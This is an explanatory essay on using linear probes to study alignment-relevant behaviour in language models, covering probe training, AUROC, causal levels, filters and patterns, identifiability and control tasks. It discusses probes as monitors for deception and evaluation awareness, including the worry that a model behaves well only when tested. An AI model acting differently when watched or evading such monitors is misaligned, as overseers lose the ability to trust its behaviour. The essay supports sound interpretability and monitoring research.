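# Using probes to find the parts of a language model that matter for alignment, and what the findings show about causes

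## What a probe is and what counts as a causal claim

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text a language model is processing. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way from input to output. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe can predict from the activations whether a request is harmful, or whether an answer is a lie, then the activations carry information about harm or lying. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and is common in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

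Alignment researchers mostly probe for a handful of behaviours. Refusal means declining a request, usually a harmful one. Honesty probes try to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones. Toxicity covers abusive and hateful text, and sycophancy means agreeing with the user rather than being accurate. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which worries people because a test is nearly useless if the model behaves well only when tested.

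*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several practical goals for understanding a model's internals, including monitoring a system for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying its internal mechanisms, and predicting how it will act in untested situations. These goals place different requirements on a probe. Monitoring needs only a signal that correlates with deception reliably enough to raise an alarm. Editing deception out of the model requires finding a place where the edit changes what the model does, and a probe with an excellent score may not have located one.

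### How a transformer builds up an activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that the layers use to pass information to each other and that does no processing itself. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

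Two kinds of parts do the adding. An attention head takes information from the residual stream at some positions and adds it at another, which is how the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Each layer has many heads, and they work in parallel. An MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, its neurons, passes each neuron through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the size of the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

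$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

and the whole stack up to that point as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and goes round again.

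An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 50-token prompt in an 80-layer model produces 4,000 activations in the residual stream alone, so anyone who reports a probe result has to say which ones the probe took as input.

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also probe one term on its own. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits separate probes to the output of every attention head, to the MLP outputs and to the residual stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures both how well a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts using only what a module adds, and how much easier the prompts become to separate in the residual stream after the module has added it. A module can score well on the first measurement and contribute nothing on the second if the stream already held the same information.

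Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so information that one layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A probe at layer 40 may therefore succeed by detecting information that layer 10 added and that no part of the model has used or changed since.

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. This is why probing work often studies directions. A direction is a fixed vector $v$, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives the amount of it in an activation $h$. MLP neurons are a partial exception to the rotation argument, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

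### Training a probe and scoring it

The working example here is evaluation awareness. Building a probe starts with labelled texts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts; both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one frames it as an evaluation and the other as real deployment. Comparing the two cancels whatever they share, but not other features that differ along with the framing, such as length, formality or the word "test" itself. Such a feature is called a confound, and a probe may end up relying on it instead of the framing.

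Next, the researchers run every prompt through the model and record activations at each layer, by default at the last token. The last token is a natural choice because each position in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. But the choice of position can determine the result. In five of the six models tested, last-token activations separated the two framings best at middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they separated the framings only in the first few layers and were near chance everywhere else.

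Then comes the fit, for which there are two common methods. Logistic regression learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$p(\text{test} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the predicted probabilities match the labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that this is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The vector $w$ is the probe direction. The other method needs no training at all: average the activations of each class and subtract,

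$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{deploy}}.$$

This is the mean difference. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) builds its probes this way.

Logistic regression can learn nearly the same direction as the mean difference. It usually includes a penalty on large weights, because with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred texts, many directions separate the training data perfectly. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that under the heaviest penalty in its search, the learned direction nearly matched the mean difference (cosine similarity 0.999 to 1.000). With 100 examples per class, every penalty setting scored almost perfectly, so the score gave no basis for choosing between them. The choice did matter on other data, where, with 2,000 examples, the mean difference at a single layer reached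 a pooled AUROC of 0.741 and the learned direction reached 0.806. A direction that classifies well can also differ from the direction along which the concept varies.

Researchers usually repeat the fit at every layer and keep the best probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained a probe on each of six training sets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all, and picked one per training set by its score on a separate task. The best of 80 will look good partly by luck, so the final score has to come from texts not used for training or selection. When data are scarce, cross-validation helps. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) split its activations into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

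Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose an honesty probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six answers correctly. If every score rose by 0.5, perhaps because the texts came from a new source, the AUROC would stay at 0.89, but every answer would be above the threshold and accuracy would fall to half.

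*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on two successors of the model they came from, but that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. For a monitor, the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than AUROC. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports both. Its probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on the evaluation sets, and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat.

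A probe's score also needs a baseline. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a probe trained on shuffled labels. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers that see only prompt length or special tokens. An untrained network is another useful baseline, because probes can score well even there. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an image network with random weights, those on the layers nearest the input cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

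A linear probe measures how accessible a property is to a linear classifier, rather than how much information about the property is present. In the same work, probes were trained on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and their error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. The later layers could not hold more information about the label than the earlier ones, because processing cannot create information about the input. They had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could separate.

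### Where probing came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. A year later, Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks and called the classifiers "probes". They compared them to thermometers placed throughout the network and insisted that the measurement must never influence the model. Language researchers soon applied probes to sentence embeddings and translation systems, and found a great deal of grammatical information in the activations. Belinkov's review describes a lasting concern about the method. The model and the probe are trained separately, and the model's own task plays no part in training the probe, so a good probe score doesn't answer the question "Does model f use the information discovered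 by probe g?" Early work had largely assumed that the model does use it.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a probe at layer 20 separates the prompts a model refuses from those it answers, with an AUROC of 0.99. A researcher can conclude from this score that refusal is decodable at layer 20. The score alone doesn't establish that the model uses this information when it refuses, or that the researcher has found the part of the model that explains refusal.

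*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models whose refusals weakened after further training on harmless data. A probe applied at the request still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, a probe carried over unchanged from the original model kept 0.38 of its separation, and one refitted to the new model kept 0.67. The original probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on 202 pairs of requests with identical word counts, so length does not explain the separation. A model can therefore carry a clear signal that a request is harmful and still answer it. The weaker signal at the end of the template makes that position a more likely cause of the weakened refusals, but this evidence is also correlational and does not establish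 a cause.

Part of the problem is that the labels on the data determine what a probe is trained to detect. Here the labels recorded whether the request was harmful, while in the layer-20 example they recorded the model's response. The two sets of labels match in a well-behaved chat model, so a probe trained on such a model could be detecting either property.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. They do this in three ways.

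- **Removal**, or ablation, deletes a component's output, or just the part of an activation that lies along a direction $w$, so that $h$ becomes $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$. If the model then stops refusing, it needed what the researchers took out, at least on the prompts they tried.
- **Addition**, or steering, puts a multiple of a direction into the activations while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. If the model then refuses harmless requests, a push along $v$ is enough to produce refusal.
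- **Swapping**, or patching, replaces an activation, or part of it, with the one the model computes on a different input. If an activation from a harmful prompt brings refusal with it into the run on a harmless prompt, later layers respond to something in that activation.

A probe's success does not guarantee that any of these will work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes detected evaluation awareness well, but that adding their directions at a single layer barely changed behaviour.

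Claiming to have explained a behaviour is stronger still. It implies that the component is the one responsible for the behaviour and that it plays the same role on prompts outside the experiment. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, then removed it in some runs and added it in others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, though the safety-related ones lay closer to one another than to refusals over missing capabilities or unclear requests. The earlier direction can therefore affect refusal without fully explaining it.

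### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) arranges causal questions in three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association, written $P(y \mid x)$, concerns what one learns from observing $x$, such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. Intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, concerns what happens when someone sets $x$ deliberately. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an everyday example: if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? Counterfactual questions concern a single case that has already happened: if my headache went away after I took aspirin, would it have gone away anyway?

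*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to language models, with refusal as the worked example.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes refusal |
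| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused refusal? | On this one run, that change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other inputs, without a further model of the causes |

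Their rule is that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. An association does not establish what an intervention would do, because a common cause can produce the association. For example, an early layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons, which could change the activation at layer 20 and, by a separate route, cause the refusal. A probe at layer 20 would then predict refusal very well, but editing layer 20 would not affect whether the model refuses. The probe's score alone cannot distinguish this model from one in which layer 20 causes the refusal.

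The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier to dispute. Joshi and colleagues hold that calling a component necessary is a counterfactual claim, namely that the output for this input would have been different without the component. They argue that such a claim needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed, and that ordinary patching does not supply one. One could reply that counterfactuals are easier to test in a language model than in a patient, because the model's weights are known and anyone can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed. The rerun seems to answer questions about that activation as a bare vector, but the reply is weaker for questions about a concept. "Would the model have refused if it had taken the request to be harmful?" presupposes an edit that changes only the judgement of harm, and rerunning the prompt cannot establish that an edit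 does this. Much interpretability work, including the Arditi paper, uses "necessary" more loosely, to mean that removing a component stops the behaviour on average over a set of prompts, which is a useful result about interventions.

The claim that a property can be decoded from a model's activations is about association, and the claim that the model uses that property is about intervention. A claim to have explained a behaviour doesn't fit neatly at the counterfactual level, because it also asserts that no other component would do as well. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate gap. An experiment can show that a set of components is sufficient without showing that it is the only such set, and if the model has redundant routes to the same output, more experiments of the same kind may never establish whether it is.

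In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. In 12.4% of the claims, the wording was two levels above the evidence, typically because the paper described a probing result as something the model "encodes". When the team stopped counting cases that rested on conventional phrasing alone, the 53.5% fell to 47.0%. Language models did most of the grading and agreed with one another only moderately, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about half". The team stresses that it measured what a reader could take away from the claims and did not test whether the findings were correct.

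Some of the mismatch comes from unsettled vocabulary. The pilot study's codebook places "encodes" and "represents" at the counterfactual level. Barez and colleagues, in a survey from the same year that is equally firm about the limits of probes, list "P is encoded" among the conclusions a probe can support. A paper that says "P is encoded" on probe evidence alone would therefore meet the survey's standard but not the codebook's. "Decodable" and "used by the model" are safer terms because each makes clear which experiment should support it.

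## What statistics and causal theory say a probe can show

### How much activations tell about a label

The least disputed reading of a probe's score treats it as a measurement of information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked this reading out for grammatical labels and the language model BERT, but their argument covers any label. Write $Y$ for the label and $h$ for the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Y$ is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows $h$:

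$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h),$$

where $H$ is entropy, in bits. A label that is "harmful" or "harmless" with equal odds has an entropy of 1 bit. Nobody can compute $H(Y \mid h)$ directly, but every probe sets an upper limit on it. For each text, take minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The expected value of this number, the cross-entropy, is never smaller than $H(Y \mid h)$. So if a probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on the balanced label, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

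A more accurate probe gives a tighter limit, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however large, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple. However, if no two texts produce the same activations, the activations provably contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Processing the text cannot add information about the label, and it loses none because one could in principle recover the text from the activations. A perfect, unrestricted probe for deception would therefore measure how much the text reveals about deception, which one could learn without looking inside the model. The same is true when the labels record the model's own response, since an unrestricted probe that reads the text could simulate the model.

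Real probes are imperfect, so a measured score depends on both how much information is present and how easy it is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with word vectors that ignore context. The activations gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In several others the estimated gain was negative, which the theory rules out. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one.

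One answer is to define usable information as what a fixed family of probes, such as all linear ones, can extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) does this and counts only the information that the activations add beyond a baseline. The resulting quantity describes the activations and not just the text. But the model itself may not use this information, because its later layers have fixed weights that may not respond to the direction the probe found.

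### Three causal stories behind one accurate probe

Suppose a probe at layer 20 separates test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, and the model also answers more carefully on the test prompts. At least three causal explanations are consistent with both observations.

- The signal drives the behaviour. Later layers read it and make the answer more careful.
- A shared cause drives both, as the mention of weapons did in the earlier refusal example. Here it could be a fixed reply format that the tests ask for.
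- The signal is a by-product. The model settles on a careful answer by layer 15, and the activation at layer 20 carries a trace of that decision which nothing later reads.

The probe's score is the same under all three explanations. Changing the signal at layer 20 would change the answers only if the signal drives them. To tell a shared cause from a by-product, a researcher could make the model careful on a deployment prompt by some other means. The signal should then appear if it is a by-product of the decision, but not if it comes from the reply format. More than one explanation can also be true, with part of the effect passing through layer 20 and part bypassing it. Editing layer 20 would then change the behaviour less than the probe's accuracy might suggest.

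By-products should be common in a transformer, since a trace stays in the residual stream until a later layer deletes it.

### Why the best detector may point the wrong way

Even if the signal does drive the behaviour, the probe's weights can mislead about where it is, because a coordinate or attention head can have a large weight without carrying the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and their argument applies to any linear classifier. They distinguish a *filter*, the weights that best extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, which gives the strength and sign of the signal in each measurement. A filter has to pick up the signal and also cancel everything that obscures it, and the cancelling can require large weights on measurements that contain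 no signal.

Two coordinates are enough to see this. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a harmful request and $-1$ for a harmless one, equally often, and let $n$ be how formal the request is, which varies independently of harm. The model computes

$$h_1 = y + n + e_1, \qquad h_2 = n + e_2,$$

where $n$ has variance 1 and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variance 0.01, all three normally distributed around zero. Only $h_1$ contains any information about harm when taken by itself. The average activation is $(1, 0)$ for harmful requests and $(-1, 0)$ for harmless ones, so the mean difference is $(2, 0)$.

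For classes like these, normally distributed with the same spread, the best linear probe is the inverse of the within-class covariance times the mean difference:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ records how the coordinates vary together among requests with the same label. Here both have variance 1.01 and their covariance is 1, because they share $n$, and so

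$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe subtracts $h_2$ from $h_1$, which cancels almost all of the formality and leaves harm. Its AUROC is 1.00 to two decimals. The mean difference, when used as a probe, uses only $h_1$, which still contains formality, and its AUROC is 0.92. But the better probe puts half its weight on $h_2$, which by itself carries no information about harm, and its direction is about 45 degrees from the mean difference.

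Now suppose someone steers with the better probe. Adding $(1, -1)$, which is almost exactly its direction, to the activation of a harmless request gives

$$(-1 + n + e_1 + 1,\; n + e_2 - 1) = (1 + (n-1) + e_1,\; (n-1) + e_2).$$

The resulting activation is what the model would have computed for a harmful request that is also one unit less formal, so the push has changed both harm and formality. If the model ignores harm and refuses informal requests, those where $h_2$ falls below some threshold, the push will increase refusals. A researcher who takes the direction for "harm" would then wrongly conclude that the model refuses because of harm. Adding the mean difference $(2, 0)$ instead turns a harmless activation into a harmful one of the same formality, so refusals don't change.

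Haufe and colleagues also give a way to get from a filter to its pattern, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance of all the data, both classes together:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h w.$$

In the example this gives $(1.03, 0)$, which points along the mean difference and correctly assigns nothing to $h_2$. The result points along the mean difference whenever the probe follows the formula above. In one of their simulations with 64 channels, the recovered patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99. The classifier weights correlated with it at only 0.44, rising to 0.76 with the best penalty on large weights.

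Language-model probes usually need a similar penalty, because with fewer texts than dimensions the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, handle this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns towards the mean difference. This fits the earlier finding that a heavily penalised logistic regression had learned almost exactly the mean difference. With $\lambda = 1$, the direction in the example is $(2.01, -1)$, about 26 degrees from the mean difference. Its AUROC is 0.997, and a third of its weight is still on $h_2$. In three language models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment were not the best steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker limit their results to the closed-form family, because a logistic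 probe fitted to few, perfectly separable examples tends towards a different direction as its penalty approaches zero.

The mean difference, however, includes the effect of any confound in the data. If the harmful requests were on average one unit less formal than the harmless ones, the mean difference in the example would itself be $(1, -1)$. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither patterns nor filters can separate processes that occur together in the data. Converting a probe to its pattern removes the weights that only cancel noise, but it doesn't correct for badly matched prompts.

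### What encoding and decoding results license about causes

A probe is a *decoding* model, meaning it predicts the label from the activations. An *encoding* model, such as the mean difference, describes how each part of the activation differs between labels. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) derive what each kind of result implies about causes. The implications depend on whether the label comes before the measured activity, like a stimulus the experimenter chooses, or after it, like the subject's response. In language models, the corresponding distinction is between labels that describe the prompt and labels that record what the model did.

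Their rules combine two tests. The first is whether a component, taken alone, differs between the classes. The second is whether it still helps a decoder that already has all the other components.

| Result for one component | If labels describe the prompt | If labels record the response |
|---|---|---|
| Differs between classes | It is an effect of the prompt's label | It may be a cause of the response, or share a hidden cause with it |
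| Does not differ | It is not an effect | It is not a cause |
| Helps the decoder, or fails to help it, with no other test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Differs, but does not help the decoder | It is an indirect effect | It is not a direct cause |
| Does not differ, but helps the decoder | It is not an effect, but supplies context | It is not a cause, but supplies context |

When the labels describe harm, $h_2$ in the example belongs in the bottom row of the table. It supplies context, since knowing how formal the request is makes $h_1$ easier to read. Suppose the same prompts are instead labeled by whether the model refused, and the model still refuses when $h_2$ is low. Both coordinates now differ between the classes, but $h_1$ differs only because it shares $n$ with $h_2$. It adds nothing once $h_2$ is known, so under the table's rules it is correctly classed as not a direct cause.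 The decoding test is informative when combined with an encoding test. Weichwald and colleagues used this combination on brain recordings from 18 people planning a reaching movement to argue that activity in some higher brain areas responded to the instruction only indirectly.

Taken alone, only an encoding result with labels that the experimenter set supports an unambiguous positive claim about causes. For a language model, that claim is about how the prompt affects the activations. It does not establish what effect the activations have on the answer, which is what alignment researchers usually care about.

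Two of the rules' assumptions also fit language models less well than they fit experiments with laboratory stimuli. The first is that the experimenter can vary the label independently of everything else. Swapping a harmless request for a harmful one changes many words at once, so a component that differs between the two requests may be an effect of any of those changes. The second is *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are statistically independent only where the causal structure makes them so. If two attention heads write the same information, neither helps a decoder that already has the other, so both would count as indirect in the table even if the model reads both.

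### Many explanations for one result

Duplicate information raises a more general problem, which statisticians call identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines its value. Often the evidence only narrows the value to a set of candidates that fit equally well, called an *equivalence class*. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers should state which class their evidence identifies.

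If two coordinates of an activation each carry an exact copy of the label, a probe can put all its weight on either copy or split it in any proportion, and the scores will be identical on every text. The later layers may use only one copy, and neither more data of the same kind nor a better training procedure will reveal which. If one copy stops matching the label on a new kind of prompt, probes that gave identical scores before will begin to disagree.

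A concept may also occupy several dimensions. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different datasets can then find different directions, depending on which part of the concept varies most in each dataset. Each direction captures a real part of the representation, so if two probes for "honesty" find different directions, that is only weak evidence that either is wrong.

How precisely a representation must be identified depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues propose that a classifier needs the weakest identification, enough to keep the two classes linearly separable, while steering needs the right subspace and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual element. To narrow the set of candidate representations, researchers need new kinds of interaction with the model. The paper compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the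 same but respond differently to a magnet. Probing on more varied data can also help, but only if the data separate the candidates. If sentiment and topic always change together, adding more text will not isolate sentiment.

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others hold the opposing view that interpretability researchers should choose good practical tests and judge methods by how they perform on them. On this view, a deception monitor is successful if it catches deception, whichever direction it uses. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test carries over to other settings only if the test has ruled out the explanations that would fail there. This seems right for a monitor meant to work on unfamiliar prompts, which is the main reason to have one. The reply is less convincing when the data in use stay close to the test data and someone keeps checking the error rate.

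### What a failed probe shows

When a probe fails, the activations may still contain the information. Suppose $y$ is $+1$ when $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign and $-1$ when they differ, with all four combinations of signs equally common and symmetric around zero. Both classes then have the same average, so a linear probe does no better than guessing, while a probe that multiplies the two coordinates classifies every example correctly. An MLP block can learn to approximate this product, so the model might well use a property that a linear probe misses. A probe can also fail because it has too little training data, or because the researcher recorded activations at the wrong token.

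In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the model to an adult. If the child can follow the clues, the adult surely can too, but a child who gets lost proves little about the adult. Yetman also argues that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Pimentel and colleagues, which says that the activations as a whole retain everything the text reveals about the label. Repeated failure is better evidence that the information is not in an accessible form at the layers and positions tested. Information can be truly absent at an early token, because the activations there cannot reflect later text.

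### When decodable information counts as representation

Many papers infer that a model represents harm because a probe can decode harm from its activations. Whether this inference is sound depends on what representation requires. One tradition in philosophy ties it to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on this view, probes provide direct evidence about representation, and nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But this standard is very easy to meet, since the activations would represent every property of the text that one could recover from them.

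Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe can establish.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong on some input.

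To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would change an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, then see whether the model does worse at the task. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so the edit has to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Harding says it is an open problem which probes qualify. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged, because one activation can carry information about several properties.

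Checking that last requirement would have exposed the flaw in the steering experiment above, because adding $(1, -1)$ lowers formality by one unit, which a probe for formality would detect. But researchers can't check every other property, so in practice they can test the requirement only for the confounds they think of.

Yetman replaces Harding's test with four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation: the internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves out misrepresentation, denying that correct and incorrect representation by themselves explain success and failure. A map that is accurate only about highways still works for a driver who stays on them. Yetman also objects that Harding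 ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain many different journeys. This second objection has some weight for alignment, since the claim that a model represents harm is meant to hold for more than one benchmark. But Harding's interest in error is also worth keeping. If a jailbreak works because the model represents a harmful request as harmless, correcting that representation should restore the refusal. The same correction should make no difference if the model represented the request correctly and complied anyway.

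Yetman gives probes too much credit on one point. He holds that if a carefully selected probe succeeds, the information is decodable and therefore exploitable by the model, since a deep network could learn anything that a small linear probe can. But the layers above the probe are already trained. Even if they could have learned to read a direction, they may not use it, and only an intervention can show whether they do. Yetman's other conditions require such evidence, so the conclusion about representation does not depend on this step.

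Honesty research often needs an even stronger standard, because a lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. Two of them, accuracy and use, correspond roughly to Harding's information and use. The other two are coherence, meaning consistent verdicts on logically related statements, and uniformity, meaning the same representation works across subjects. A probe that separates true from false statements about cities, but goes wrong on negated statements or other subjects, would fail these conditions however well it scored on the original statements.

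## Testing probes where the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain what a language model represents when it refuses a request, so it is hard to tell whether a probe's result there is correct. Researchers have therefore built tasks where the right answer is known. In some, the labels are random, or the property is useless to the model or absent from it, so a high probe score is misleading. In the most famous task, a board game, the rules determine what a correct internal representation would contain and how editing it should change the output.

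### Random labels and selectivity

A probe can learn a task from its training labels without relying on anything the model inferred. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised control tasks to measure this. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. Information about grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can succeed on new sentences only because words recur.

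The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe can memorise so well that its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

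Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relied on it there. Alignment researchers who keep the layer with the best score may likewise be choosing the one where a confound is easiest to read.

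The measure has critics. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could be responsible for success on random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a random model, so the activations must contribute too. Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task always gives a word the same tag, which makes pure memorising the best strategy, whereas in real language a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. This matters for probes of harm and deception, which are properties of whole texts.

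One solution is to randomise whatever recurs in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe could score well just by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

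Shuffling labels one example at a time is a much weaker test. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this for three vision-language models. Probes for the random labels had an accuracy of about 0.48, while the real probes, which detected whether the model had received the image, peaked at 0.99 or more. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) likewise reports that a type of probe that predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers with 88% accuracy performed at chance with random labels. But however much a probe memorises, it can't predict labels on new inputs when the labels have no connection to the inputs. A result at chance therefore shows that the test data did not leak into training, but not that the real probe avoids confounds.

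High selectivity doesn't show that the activations encode the target property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that they do, but this overstates the evidence, because a probe that detects informality instead of harm would also be highly selective.

### Properties the model had no use for

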